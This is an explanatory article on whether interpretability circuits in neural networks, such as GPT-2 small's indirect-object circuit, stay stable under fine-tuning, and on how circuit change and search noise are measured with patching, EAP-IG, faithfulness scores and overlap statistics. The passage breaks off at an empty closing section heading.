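# Stability of circuits under fine-tuning and small weight changes

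## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to be stable?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as recognising a car in a photograph or working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. Circuits are a main subject of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Most descriptions of a circuit cover a single network with fixed weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. But developers usually train networks further for particular purposes, and this fine-tuning shifts the weights a little. Whether circuits survive the shift is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints that each cover one or a few models.

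### Features and the weights between them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, one for each neuron. The next layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit its training data.

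*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and much later work on circuits starts from its definitions. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons whose value rises when the input has some identifiable property. The simplest direction is a single neuron. For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in the family responds to a different orientation. Other neurons are harder to interpret, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of cases like this, the paper defines features as directions, which allows several neurons together to represent one property.

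A circuit is then a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The features are the nodes of a graph, and the connections are its edges. If *u* is a direction in one layer, *v* a direction in the next and *W* the weight matrix between the layers, the edge from *u* to *v* has the weight *v*ᵀ*Wu*. When both directions are single neurons, this is one entry of *W*. We can start to interpret these weights once we know which features they connect. For instance, a car detector in the middle layers of InceptionV1 draws on wheel features in the lower part of its field of view and car window features in the upper part.

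Olah and colleagues concluded from this that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, which can be tested. Fine-tuning also changes weights, but nobody chooses those changes with the circuit in mind.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this stream as a shared communication channel: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer ℓ, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

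h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ), where h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}).

The attention term is the sum of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. Two of its weight matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and two more determine what it takes from them and how it writes the result. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. MLP layers also often supply stored facts.

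Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can study each one's contribution separately. Many therefore use these components, rather than features, as the nodes of a circuit. An edge is then the influence of one component's output on another's input. Other researchers use features as nodes and extract them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that learn to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Both are called circuits, but a result about one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

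### Ablation and patching, on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit of the coarser kind. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The paper measures success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averages 3.56, and the model ranks the right name above the other 99.3% of the time.

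One can test whether a head matters for this by ablating it, which means removing its output and measuring how the score changes. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they instead replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The mean preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the presence of a name in a certain position, and removes the information about which name it is.

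Patching is more selective, since it swaps in the activations from one particular other input. Applied to the Mary sentence, the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe goes like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the output of one head at the last word.
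2. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the scores. If the logit difference falls towards "John", the head carries information about who the recipient is.

The two sentences have the same grammar and the same names in the same opening positions. They differ only in who gives the drink, so the patch isolates that one fact. Copying in the opposite direction, from the original sentence into the altered one, tests whether this head alone is enough to bring "Mary" back. A head can be necessary but not sufficient if it must work with another head, or sufficient but not necessary if another head can do the same job. A variant called path patching replaces a head's output only along the route to one chosen receiver, so it tests an edge, whereas ordinary patching tests a node.

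Wang and colleagues used such interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three types of head form its main path. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that this name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other heads have smaller roles, and two of them make the right answer less likely. With the rest of the model's attention heads mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness.

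In this work, removing all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads perform the mechanism's last step. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, now copied the name. A circuit with backup heads can therefore lose important nodes while the behaviour continues, and a fine-tuned model that still answers "Mary" may no longer be using the heads identified in the original analysis.

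### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model, usually on far less data and with small steps, so most weights end up near their starting values. Fine-tuning methods differ in their training objectives.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one to the other. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to the gap in a frozen copy of the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers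 more likely. The reward function may be a learned model of human preferences or a program that checks a calculation. Because the model is trained on its own answers, the training signal depends on what it already tends to write.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts which numbers training can change, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the product has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adding the product still changes nearly every weight the layer uses, and the overall change can be large even though its rank is low.

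Stability matters for interpretability because analyzing a circuit is slow and laborious, and people mostly use fine-tuned models. An analysis of a base model helps with its fine-tuned versions only if the circuit carries over to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, says that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from another random seed, or at an earlier step of training. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if circuits turned out not to recur across models, the field would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

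### Three questions inside the word "stable"

A circuit can be called stable under fine-tuning in three senses. It is structurally stable if a search finds the same nodes and edges before and after. It is functionally stable if the original nodes and edges still carry out the same computation in the new model. It can also be stable in the sense that each feature still responds to the same property of the input. This third sense is easy to miss because researchers have used "feature" both for a property of the input and for the network's internal representation of it, as a reply in the online discussion *What is a circuit?* notes. Fine-tuning could leave the representation in place but change the property it responds to.

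A toy circuit shows that the answers are independent. Let node A be 1 when a picture contains wheels and 0 otherwise, and let node B be the same for car windows. Node C computes ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Node D, the network's score for "car", equals C. The circuit has the edges A→C, B→C and C→D, each with weight 1. Suppose a search keeps every edge whose removal changes D by at least 0.1 on some picture.

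| Change in the weights | Same nodes and edges found? | Do the old parts still do the job? | Do A, B and C mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C→D goes from 1 to −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new edge A→D appears, with weight 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A comes to respond to windows and B to wheels | Yes | Yes | No |

If we flip the sign of C→D, the search still returns the same three edges and C still fires for wheels together with windows, but a picture of a car now scores lower than a picture of an empty street. If we instead add a weak edge A→D, the search returns four edges. The Jaccard index of the old and new circuits, which is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, is then only 0.75, yet the old three edges, run alone, still separate cars from everything else exactly as before. If A and B trade roles, no output changes on any picture, because C just adds them up,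 but anyone who used A as a wheel detector would now be wrong.

These are larger jumps than a short fine-tuning run is likely to produce, and real networks are less tidy, but the separations have counterparts in them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Every head would still do the same job, although every feature direction would have moved. Nothing about fine-tuning favours exactly this rotation, but the example shows that different directions can implement the same function.

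Function does not determine the subgraph either. The definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require a circuit to be the smallest one that works, since finding the smallest is computationally intractable. Many circuits therefore satisfy the definition for the same model and task. For example, adding a node that contributes nothing, or re-expressing a node in other coordinates, gives a new circuit that is as faithful as the old one. If a search returns a different subgraph after fine-tuning, it may just have picked another of these circuits.

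Trained networks can behave identically and still have circuits of different sizes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a preprint, describes 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones, all of which reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. They tested each set by replacing its activations with those from another input, and required the output to change to match that input more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These networks differ in their whole training history, whereas a base model and its fine-tuned version are much more closely related.

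The opposite error is to read too much into a search that finds the same parts again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), another preprint, compares circuits across tasks in language models. Circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task, but circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, and ablating one hurt other tasks as much as its own. If the same heads turn up for almost any task, finding them again after fine-tuning is weak evidence that one particular mechanism has survived. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of the task to the next.

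"Stability" can also describe how consistent a circuit search is on a model whose weights don't change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses the word for whether a search returns the same circuit when the example data change. Barez and colleagues include robustness to random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts in their criteria for evaluating circuit discovery. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work that found that even different sentence templates for the IOI task lead to systematically different circuits. This matters for fine-tuning because a search that gives inconsistent results on a fixed model will seem to find structural change in a model whose weights have changed.

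### Real mechanisms and random paths

The three questions are about whether a circuit survives. Survival might also help to tell real circuits from artefacts of the search. The idea is that a mechanism built by training should keep working when the weights change slightly, whereas there is no reason to expect this of a path picked at random.

There is a sensible argument behind it. Training built the mechanism because it reduced the model's errors. As long as the fine-tuning data still call for the behaviour, an update that damages the mechanism raises the error, and later updates will tend to repair it. Backup components like those in the IOI circuit also let the mechanism tolerate some damage. Nothing comparable protects what a random path computes. But this argument depends on the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned only on arithmetic for a thousand steps gets little correction if it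 becomes worse at working out who received the drink. Also, a network's activations vary continuously with its weights in all the usual architectures, so a small enough change leaves every path nearly as it was. A circuit's survival under fine-tuning is therefore evidence only if it survives better than a random path does under the same change.

"Random path" has at least three meanings, and how much such a comparison can show depends on which one is used. One is a random subgraph of the same model, about the same size as the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built such subgraphs by taking random walks from the model's input to its output and combining them until the subgraph had a chosen number of edges. Comparing the circuit with these subgraphs tests whether its particular parts matter or whether any random subgraph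 of that size would do as well.

It can also mean a subgraph that the ordinary search finds in a network with no learned mechanisms, because its weights are shuffled or untrained. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The search selects this subgraph as carefully as it would a real circuit, so the comparison tests the search method. If the method also produces neat and stable circuits in a shuffled network, neatness and stability are weak evidence of a mechanism.

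Finally, people use the phrase for a path whose nodes are strongly active but have no causal effect on the output. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. A chain of such nodes may look like a mechanism to anyone who examines only activations, but ablating it leaves the output unchanged. These paths are a problem for the idea that stability identifies real mechanisms, because gradient descent makes little or no change to weights that don't affect the error. Fine-tuning could therefore change an idle path less than a working one, and anyone who relied on stability without also testing for causal effect would mistake the idle path for the mechanism.

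## How is a change in a circuit measured, and how noisy is the measurement?

After fine-tuning a model whose IOI circuit is known, researchers can measure how the circuit changed in two ways. A transfer test measures functional stability. Researchers keep the original circuit's nodes and edges, ablate everything else in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of its performance remains. Re-discovery measures structural stability. Researchers repeat the original search on the fine-tuned model and compare the new graph with the old one.

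A transfer test doesn't require a second search, but it can't detect parts that fine-tuning added alongside the old ones. Re-discovery can find them, but its result depends on the search method.

### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The obvious way to search is to patch every edge in turn and see how much the output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, so this is slow even for a small model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which works as follows:

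1. Collect pairs of prompts. In the clean prompt "John" gives the drink, and in the corrupted prompt a third person such as "Sally" does, so the model has no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". Choose a metric *M*, such as the logit difference, and define the loss as *L* = −*M*.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every node *u*: *z*ᵤ on the clean prompt and *z*′ᵤ on the corrupted one.
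3. Turn the prompts into embeddings *x* and *x*′, the vectors that represent their tokens at the model's input. Run the model on *m* blends of the two and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's input.
4. Give the edge from *u* to *v* the score

   (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂(input of *v*), with *k* running from 1 to *m*.

5. Average the scores over all prompt pairs and keep the *n* edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

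The score multiplies the change in *u*'s output between the prompts by the sensitivity of the loss to *v*'s input, averaged over the blends. This product estimates how much the loss would rise if we patched the edge. We ignore the sign in step 5 because an edge that works against the right answer is still part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues mostly used a greedy version of the cut-off, which starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This avoids adding edges that have no path through the circuit to the output.

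With *m* = 1 the formula reduces to plain EAP, which uses only the gradient on the clean prompt. This can fail, as a toy example shows. Suppose nodes P and Q both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's answer is R = min(1, P + Q). On the clean prompt the sum is 2, so a slight change in P or Q leaves R at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP scores both edges 0. Patching the edges one at a time also gives 0, because either node alone keeps R at 1. With five blends, the number Hanna and colleagues chose, the sum takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Slight changes in P or Q affect R only at the first two values, so EAP-IG scores each edge 2/5.

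In GPT-2 small, the improvement was large on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. But EAP-IG is still an approximation. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from actual patching soon exceeded 0.8.

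### What a faithfulness score depends on

Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as (*c* − *b*′)/(*b* − *b*′). The full model scores *b* on the clean prompts and *b*′ on the corrupted prompts, and *c* is the circuit's score when every edge outside it carries activations from the corrupted prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, *b* is 3.80 and *b*′ is 0.03, so a circuit that scores 3.23 has a faithfulness of 3.20/3.77, or about 0.85.

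In a transfer test, *b* and *b*′ come from the fine-tuned model, which can make faithfulness misleading. If fine-tuning raises the full model's score to 5.00 while the old circuit still scores 3.23, the circuit's faithfulness drops to 3.20/4.97, or 0.64. The circuit works as well as before, but the model has gained something outside it. Researchers should therefore also report the raw scores.

The score also depends heavily on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any such test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to put in place of the removed activations, and whether to ablate at every token. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes at particular token positions. When Miller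 and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially, with a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Replacing the mean with activations from another prompt lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

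Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt first and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

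Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the right one, using a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries nothing useful except the position of each character. Setting that edge to zero destroys the position information and breaks the program, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Replacing its activations with those from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string, so by this test the edge does not belong. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether providing the position information counts as part of the task.

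A transfer test should therefore use the same ablation method on both models and take the replacement activations from the model under test. Even then, the test misses fine-tuning changes to anything that is constant across all the prompts, such as how the model determines that it should output a name, because patching between prompts leaves these changes in place.

### Overlap, and how much of it is chance

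When circuit discovery is re-run on the changed model, the old and new circuits are usually compared by their Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number of different edges they contain together. If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 70, they contain 130 different edges together, so the index is 70/130, or 0.54. The new circuit keeps 70% of the old one's edges, although an index of 0.54 could suggest that it keeps only about half. In general, if two circuits of equal size share a fraction *s* of their edges, the index is *s*/(2 − *s*). The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If the new circuit has only 50 edges, all from the old one, the index is 0.5 even though there are no new edges.

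Some overlap between the old and new circuits arises by chance. Suppose the new circuit contains a fraction *q* of the model's components, picked at random. Each component of the old circuit then has a probability *q* of being in the new one, so on average the new circuit contains a fraction *q* of the old circuit. If the old circuit also contains a fraction *q* of the model's components, the Jaccard index is about *q*/(2 − *q*).

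The overlap expected by chance is tiny for edges. Two random circuits of 300 edges in GPT-2 small share about three edges, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.005. Chance overlap can be much higher for nodes, because the model has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers. Two random sets of 100 of these share about 64, which gives an index of 0.47. A node overlap of 0.5 may therefore be barely above chance if the circuits are large.

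Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, to compute the exact probability of a chance overlap. If the old circuit contains *K* of the *N* possible components and the new circuit's *n* components are drawn at random, the probability that the two share exactly *k* is C(*K*, *k*) · C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Summing this over the observed overlap and all larger ones gives the probability of an overlap at least that large by chance.

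Better-than-chance overlap is weak evidence that a particular mechanism survived fine-tuning, though. In their experiments, circuits for different tasks in the same model often had an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15, whereas chance gives about 0.01 or less for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. To argue that the mechanism survived, researchers need an overlap clearly above that between circuits for two unrelated tasks.

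### Why the two measurements can disagree

We can extend the toy case to get a circuit that passes the transfer test but isn't found in re-discovery. Suppose the edge from P to R has a weight of 1.01, the edge from Q to R has a weight of 1.00, and the search keeps only one edge. The EAP-IG scores are 0.404 and 0.400, so the search keeps P's edge. Fine-tuning then lowers the weight of P's edge to 0.99 and its score to 0.396, so the new search keeps Q's edge instead. The old and new circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. But P's edge alone still produces 0.99 of the model's answer, so the old circuit has a faithfulness of 0.99.

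A circuit can also contain nearly all the right parts and still fail because it lacks a link that the other parts depend on. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. In Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, a circuit that met the same condition reached only 51%.

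They also ran circuits for one task on the prompts of another. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of this came from pairs with very low or very high overlap. In the middle range, overlap predicted little about faithfulness. For instance, the circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference. These experiments compared tasks within one model, but the same reasoning applies to one task in two models.

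### How much circuits vary when the weights stay the same

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary when the model is unchanged, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. To estimate how much the circuits depend on the sample of prompts, they drew 100 new sets from the original set with replacement (bootstrap resampling). They ran the whole search on each set and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the experiment with newly generated prompts of the same kind and with paraphrases.

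The average edge overlap was 0.56 under bootstrap resampling, 0.79 with new prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. For circuits of equal size, 0.56 means that two circuits from the same unchanged model share about 72% of their edges. The averages conceal large differences between models and tasks:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
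| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

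These figures are a noise floor for claims about fine-tuning. An overlap of 0.6 between a base model and its fine-tuned version would indicate a clear change for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where every sample gave the same circuit. For IOI in either Llama model, the same overlap would be well within the variation that bootstrap resampling alone causes.

Oddly, resampling the prompts changes the circuits more than rewording the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But the circuits from the bootstrap samples were also much worse. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, their output differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts. Some of the low overlaps may therefore be due to failed searches rather than a mechanism that is hard to identify.

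The variation arises at several stages of the search. When each edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, without the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The cut-off then amplifies small differences in the average scores, because they can determine whether an edge near the threshold is included in the circuit.

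Changing the search settings can matter even more. Seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model differed in how they estimated effects, combined scores over prompts and chose replacement activations. The lowest overlaps with the median circuit of the seven were 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI. However, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so these extremes don't show that good circuits are this unstable. In GPT-2 small, 330 searches for the Greater-Than circuit with varied settings together selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Most searches seem to find the same small core of edges plus others that vary from search to search, and the Jaccard index gives both kinds the same weight.

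Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard. They studied three simple tasks, small models and one family of search methods, so researchers studying fine-tuning should measure the noise on their own model and task.

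Using the same prompts and settings for the base and fine-tuned models cancels part of the noise, since EAP-IG has no random steps and would return the same circuit for an unchanged model. But an edge near the cut-off can still drop out because its score moved slightly, and on another set of prompts it might have dropped out without any fine-tuning. A fairer comparison runs the search on the base model with one sample of prompts, A, and on both models with a second sample, B. If fine-tuning has changed the circuit, the base model's circuit from A should overlap less with the fine-tuned model's circuit from B than with the base model's circuit from B, and this should hold over many pairs of samples.

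### Several circuits for one behaviour

More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but they would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. In the toy case, P's edge and Q's edge are each enough on their own, so no amount of data would identify one of them as the true circuit. Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability they measured. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since sampling noise and errors in the gradient estimates could produce the same pattern.

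Hanna and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to be complete as well narrows the choice. A complete circuit includes every important part, even those that work against the right answer. In the toy case, only the circuit with both edges is complete. But nobody has a reliable, low-compute test for completeness in a real model.

The measured change may also depend on whether we compare edges or attention heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), a preprint, examines transformers that predict the next step of artificial proofs. The overlap of exact edges was low, and sometimes no better than a random baseline, depending on which version of the circuit the researchers extracted and how they pruned it, but the set of selected attention heads stayed stable. This supports claims about which heads take part more strongly than claims about how they connect.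 However, the result comes from one synthetic task, and heads also overlap more by chance because there are far fewer of them than edges.

### Stability across inputs is a different property

*Certified Circuits* addresses the noise that comes from the choice of examples. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability *p*, runs a search of the user's choice on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the runs show with high confidence that the search selects it more than a fraction *τ* of the time. It excludes the component if the search omits it that consistently, and otherwise abstains. The paper proves that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to *r* examples does not change the decisions to include or exclude components, where *r* is log(1.5 − *τ*)/log *p*, rounded down.

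For image models, the main experiments used *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, which gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image out of 50. For GPT-2 small, *r* ranged from 8 to 59 with 100 prompts. The highest value required *p* = 0.99, which leaves each run with about one prompt on average. A circuit found this way contains what the search repeatedly finds from very little data. On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits still matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Many of the edges that appear in only some runs therefore seem dispensable.

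The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the weights. The proof keeps the model and the search fixed and varies only the dataset, whereas fine-tuning can change how often the search selects any given edge. Researchers could still certify a circuit in each model separately. If an edge is certified as included in the base model's circuit and excluded from the fine-tuned model's, the choice of a few prompts can't explain the difference. Edges on which the method abstains would remain undecided, and the result would still depend on the ablation method.

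Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses "circuit stability" differently, to mean whether a single model uses the same circuit across different versions of a task. He divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on each group. He compared the groups by the rank correlation of their edge scores. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Neither this kind of stability nor stability under fine-tuning implies the other.

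One could also compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by rank correlation, which would avoid the cut-off. But rank correlation gives thousands of edges that barely matter the same weight as the important ones. When Hanna and colleagues ranked all edges, plain EAP matched the order from actual patching more closely than EAP-IG did, even though EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits.

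## How far does a small weight change move a circuit?

When a circuit's nodes are features, its edges are simple functions of the weights, so we can calculate how far a weight change moves an edge. That distance depends much more on the direction of the weight change than on its size.

### The effect on one edge

Let *W* be a weight matrix between two layers of *n* neurons each, and let *u* and *v* be feature directions of length 1. The edge from *u* to *v* has strength *v*ᵀ*Wu*, so an update from *W* to *W* + *D* changes its strength by exactly *v*ᵀ*Du*.

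We can measure the size of an update *D* by its Frobenius norm *F*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the *n*² entries of *D* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Then *F* is about *ns*. The change in the edge is the sum of *v*ᵢ*D*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ over all *i* and *j*. Its variance is *s*² times the sum of *v*ᵢ²*u*ⱼ², and that sum is 1 because *u* and *v* have length 1. So a random update typically changes an edge by *s*, or about *F*/*n*.

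Let *D* = *F* *vu*ᵀ, a rank-one matrix of the same size. Then *v*ᵀ*Du* = *F*, the largest change an update of this size can make to the edge. This aligned update moves the edge *n* times as far as a typical random one.

For example, let *n* be 4,096 and let the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. *W* then has size 4,096 × 0.02, or about 82, and a 1% update has size 0.82. Two unrelated directions have an edge of about 0.02 between them by chance, and we can compare this incidental edge with a strong edge of 1.

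| Update to *W* | Size *F* | Typical shift in an edge | Share of a strong edge (1) | Share of an incidental edge (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1% of *W* | 0.82 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Random, 20% of *W* | 16 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 20% |
| Random, as large as *W* | 82 | 0.02 | 2% | 100% |
| Aligned with the edge, 1% of *W* | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82% | 4,100% |

Both the strong edge and the incidental edge survive the 1% random update. Random noise would have to be close to the size of *W* itself to swamp the incidental edge and leave the strong one nearly intact, so a noise test of whether a circuit is real needs noise that large.

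The aligned update has such a large effect because of its direction. Its low rank alone would not be enough. A rank-one update *F* *ba*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* also have length 1, changes the edge by *F*(*v*·*b*)(*a*·*u*). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so if *a* and *b* are random, the edge again moves by about *F*/4,096. If both cosines are 0.1, still a weak alignment, the edge moves by 0.008, about 41 times as far.

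Fine-tuning updates are not random in this sense. If a layer receives the input *x*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, one step of plain gradient descent on that input changes *W* by −*η* *gx*ᵀ, where *η* is the step size. The edge from *u* to *v* then changes by −*η*(*v*·*g*)(*u*·*x*). This change is large when *u* is active in the fine-tuning data and the loss is sensitive to *v*. It is zero if *u* is completely inactive or the loss is completely insensitive to *v*. Real fine-tuning sums many such steps, and common optimisers rescale individual entries, so real updates follow this pattern only partly. Even so, we can infer little about a particular circuit from the size of the update unless we also know which features the data activated.

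### From one edge to a path

In a purely linear network, the strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its edges. If random updates independently change each of *k* edges by a small fraction *δ*, the path changes by a fraction of about √*k* × *δ*. For three strong edges and 1% random updates, this is 0.035%. A path of three incidental edges has a strength of only 0.000008, but it is also stable in relative terms, changing by about 1.7%.

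If aligned updates to all three matrices each add 0.82 to their edge, the strong path grows from 1 to 1.82³, or about 6. If they each subtract 0.82, it shrinks to 0.18³, or about 0.006. Aligned updates can also increase the incidental path from 0.000008 to 0.84³, or about 0.59. Three updates of 1% could therefore, in principle, almost erase a working path or build a new one more than half as strong as the original. Real fine-tuning does not concentrate its whole update on three edges, so these figures are upper limits on what updates of this size can do.

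### Where the estimate fails

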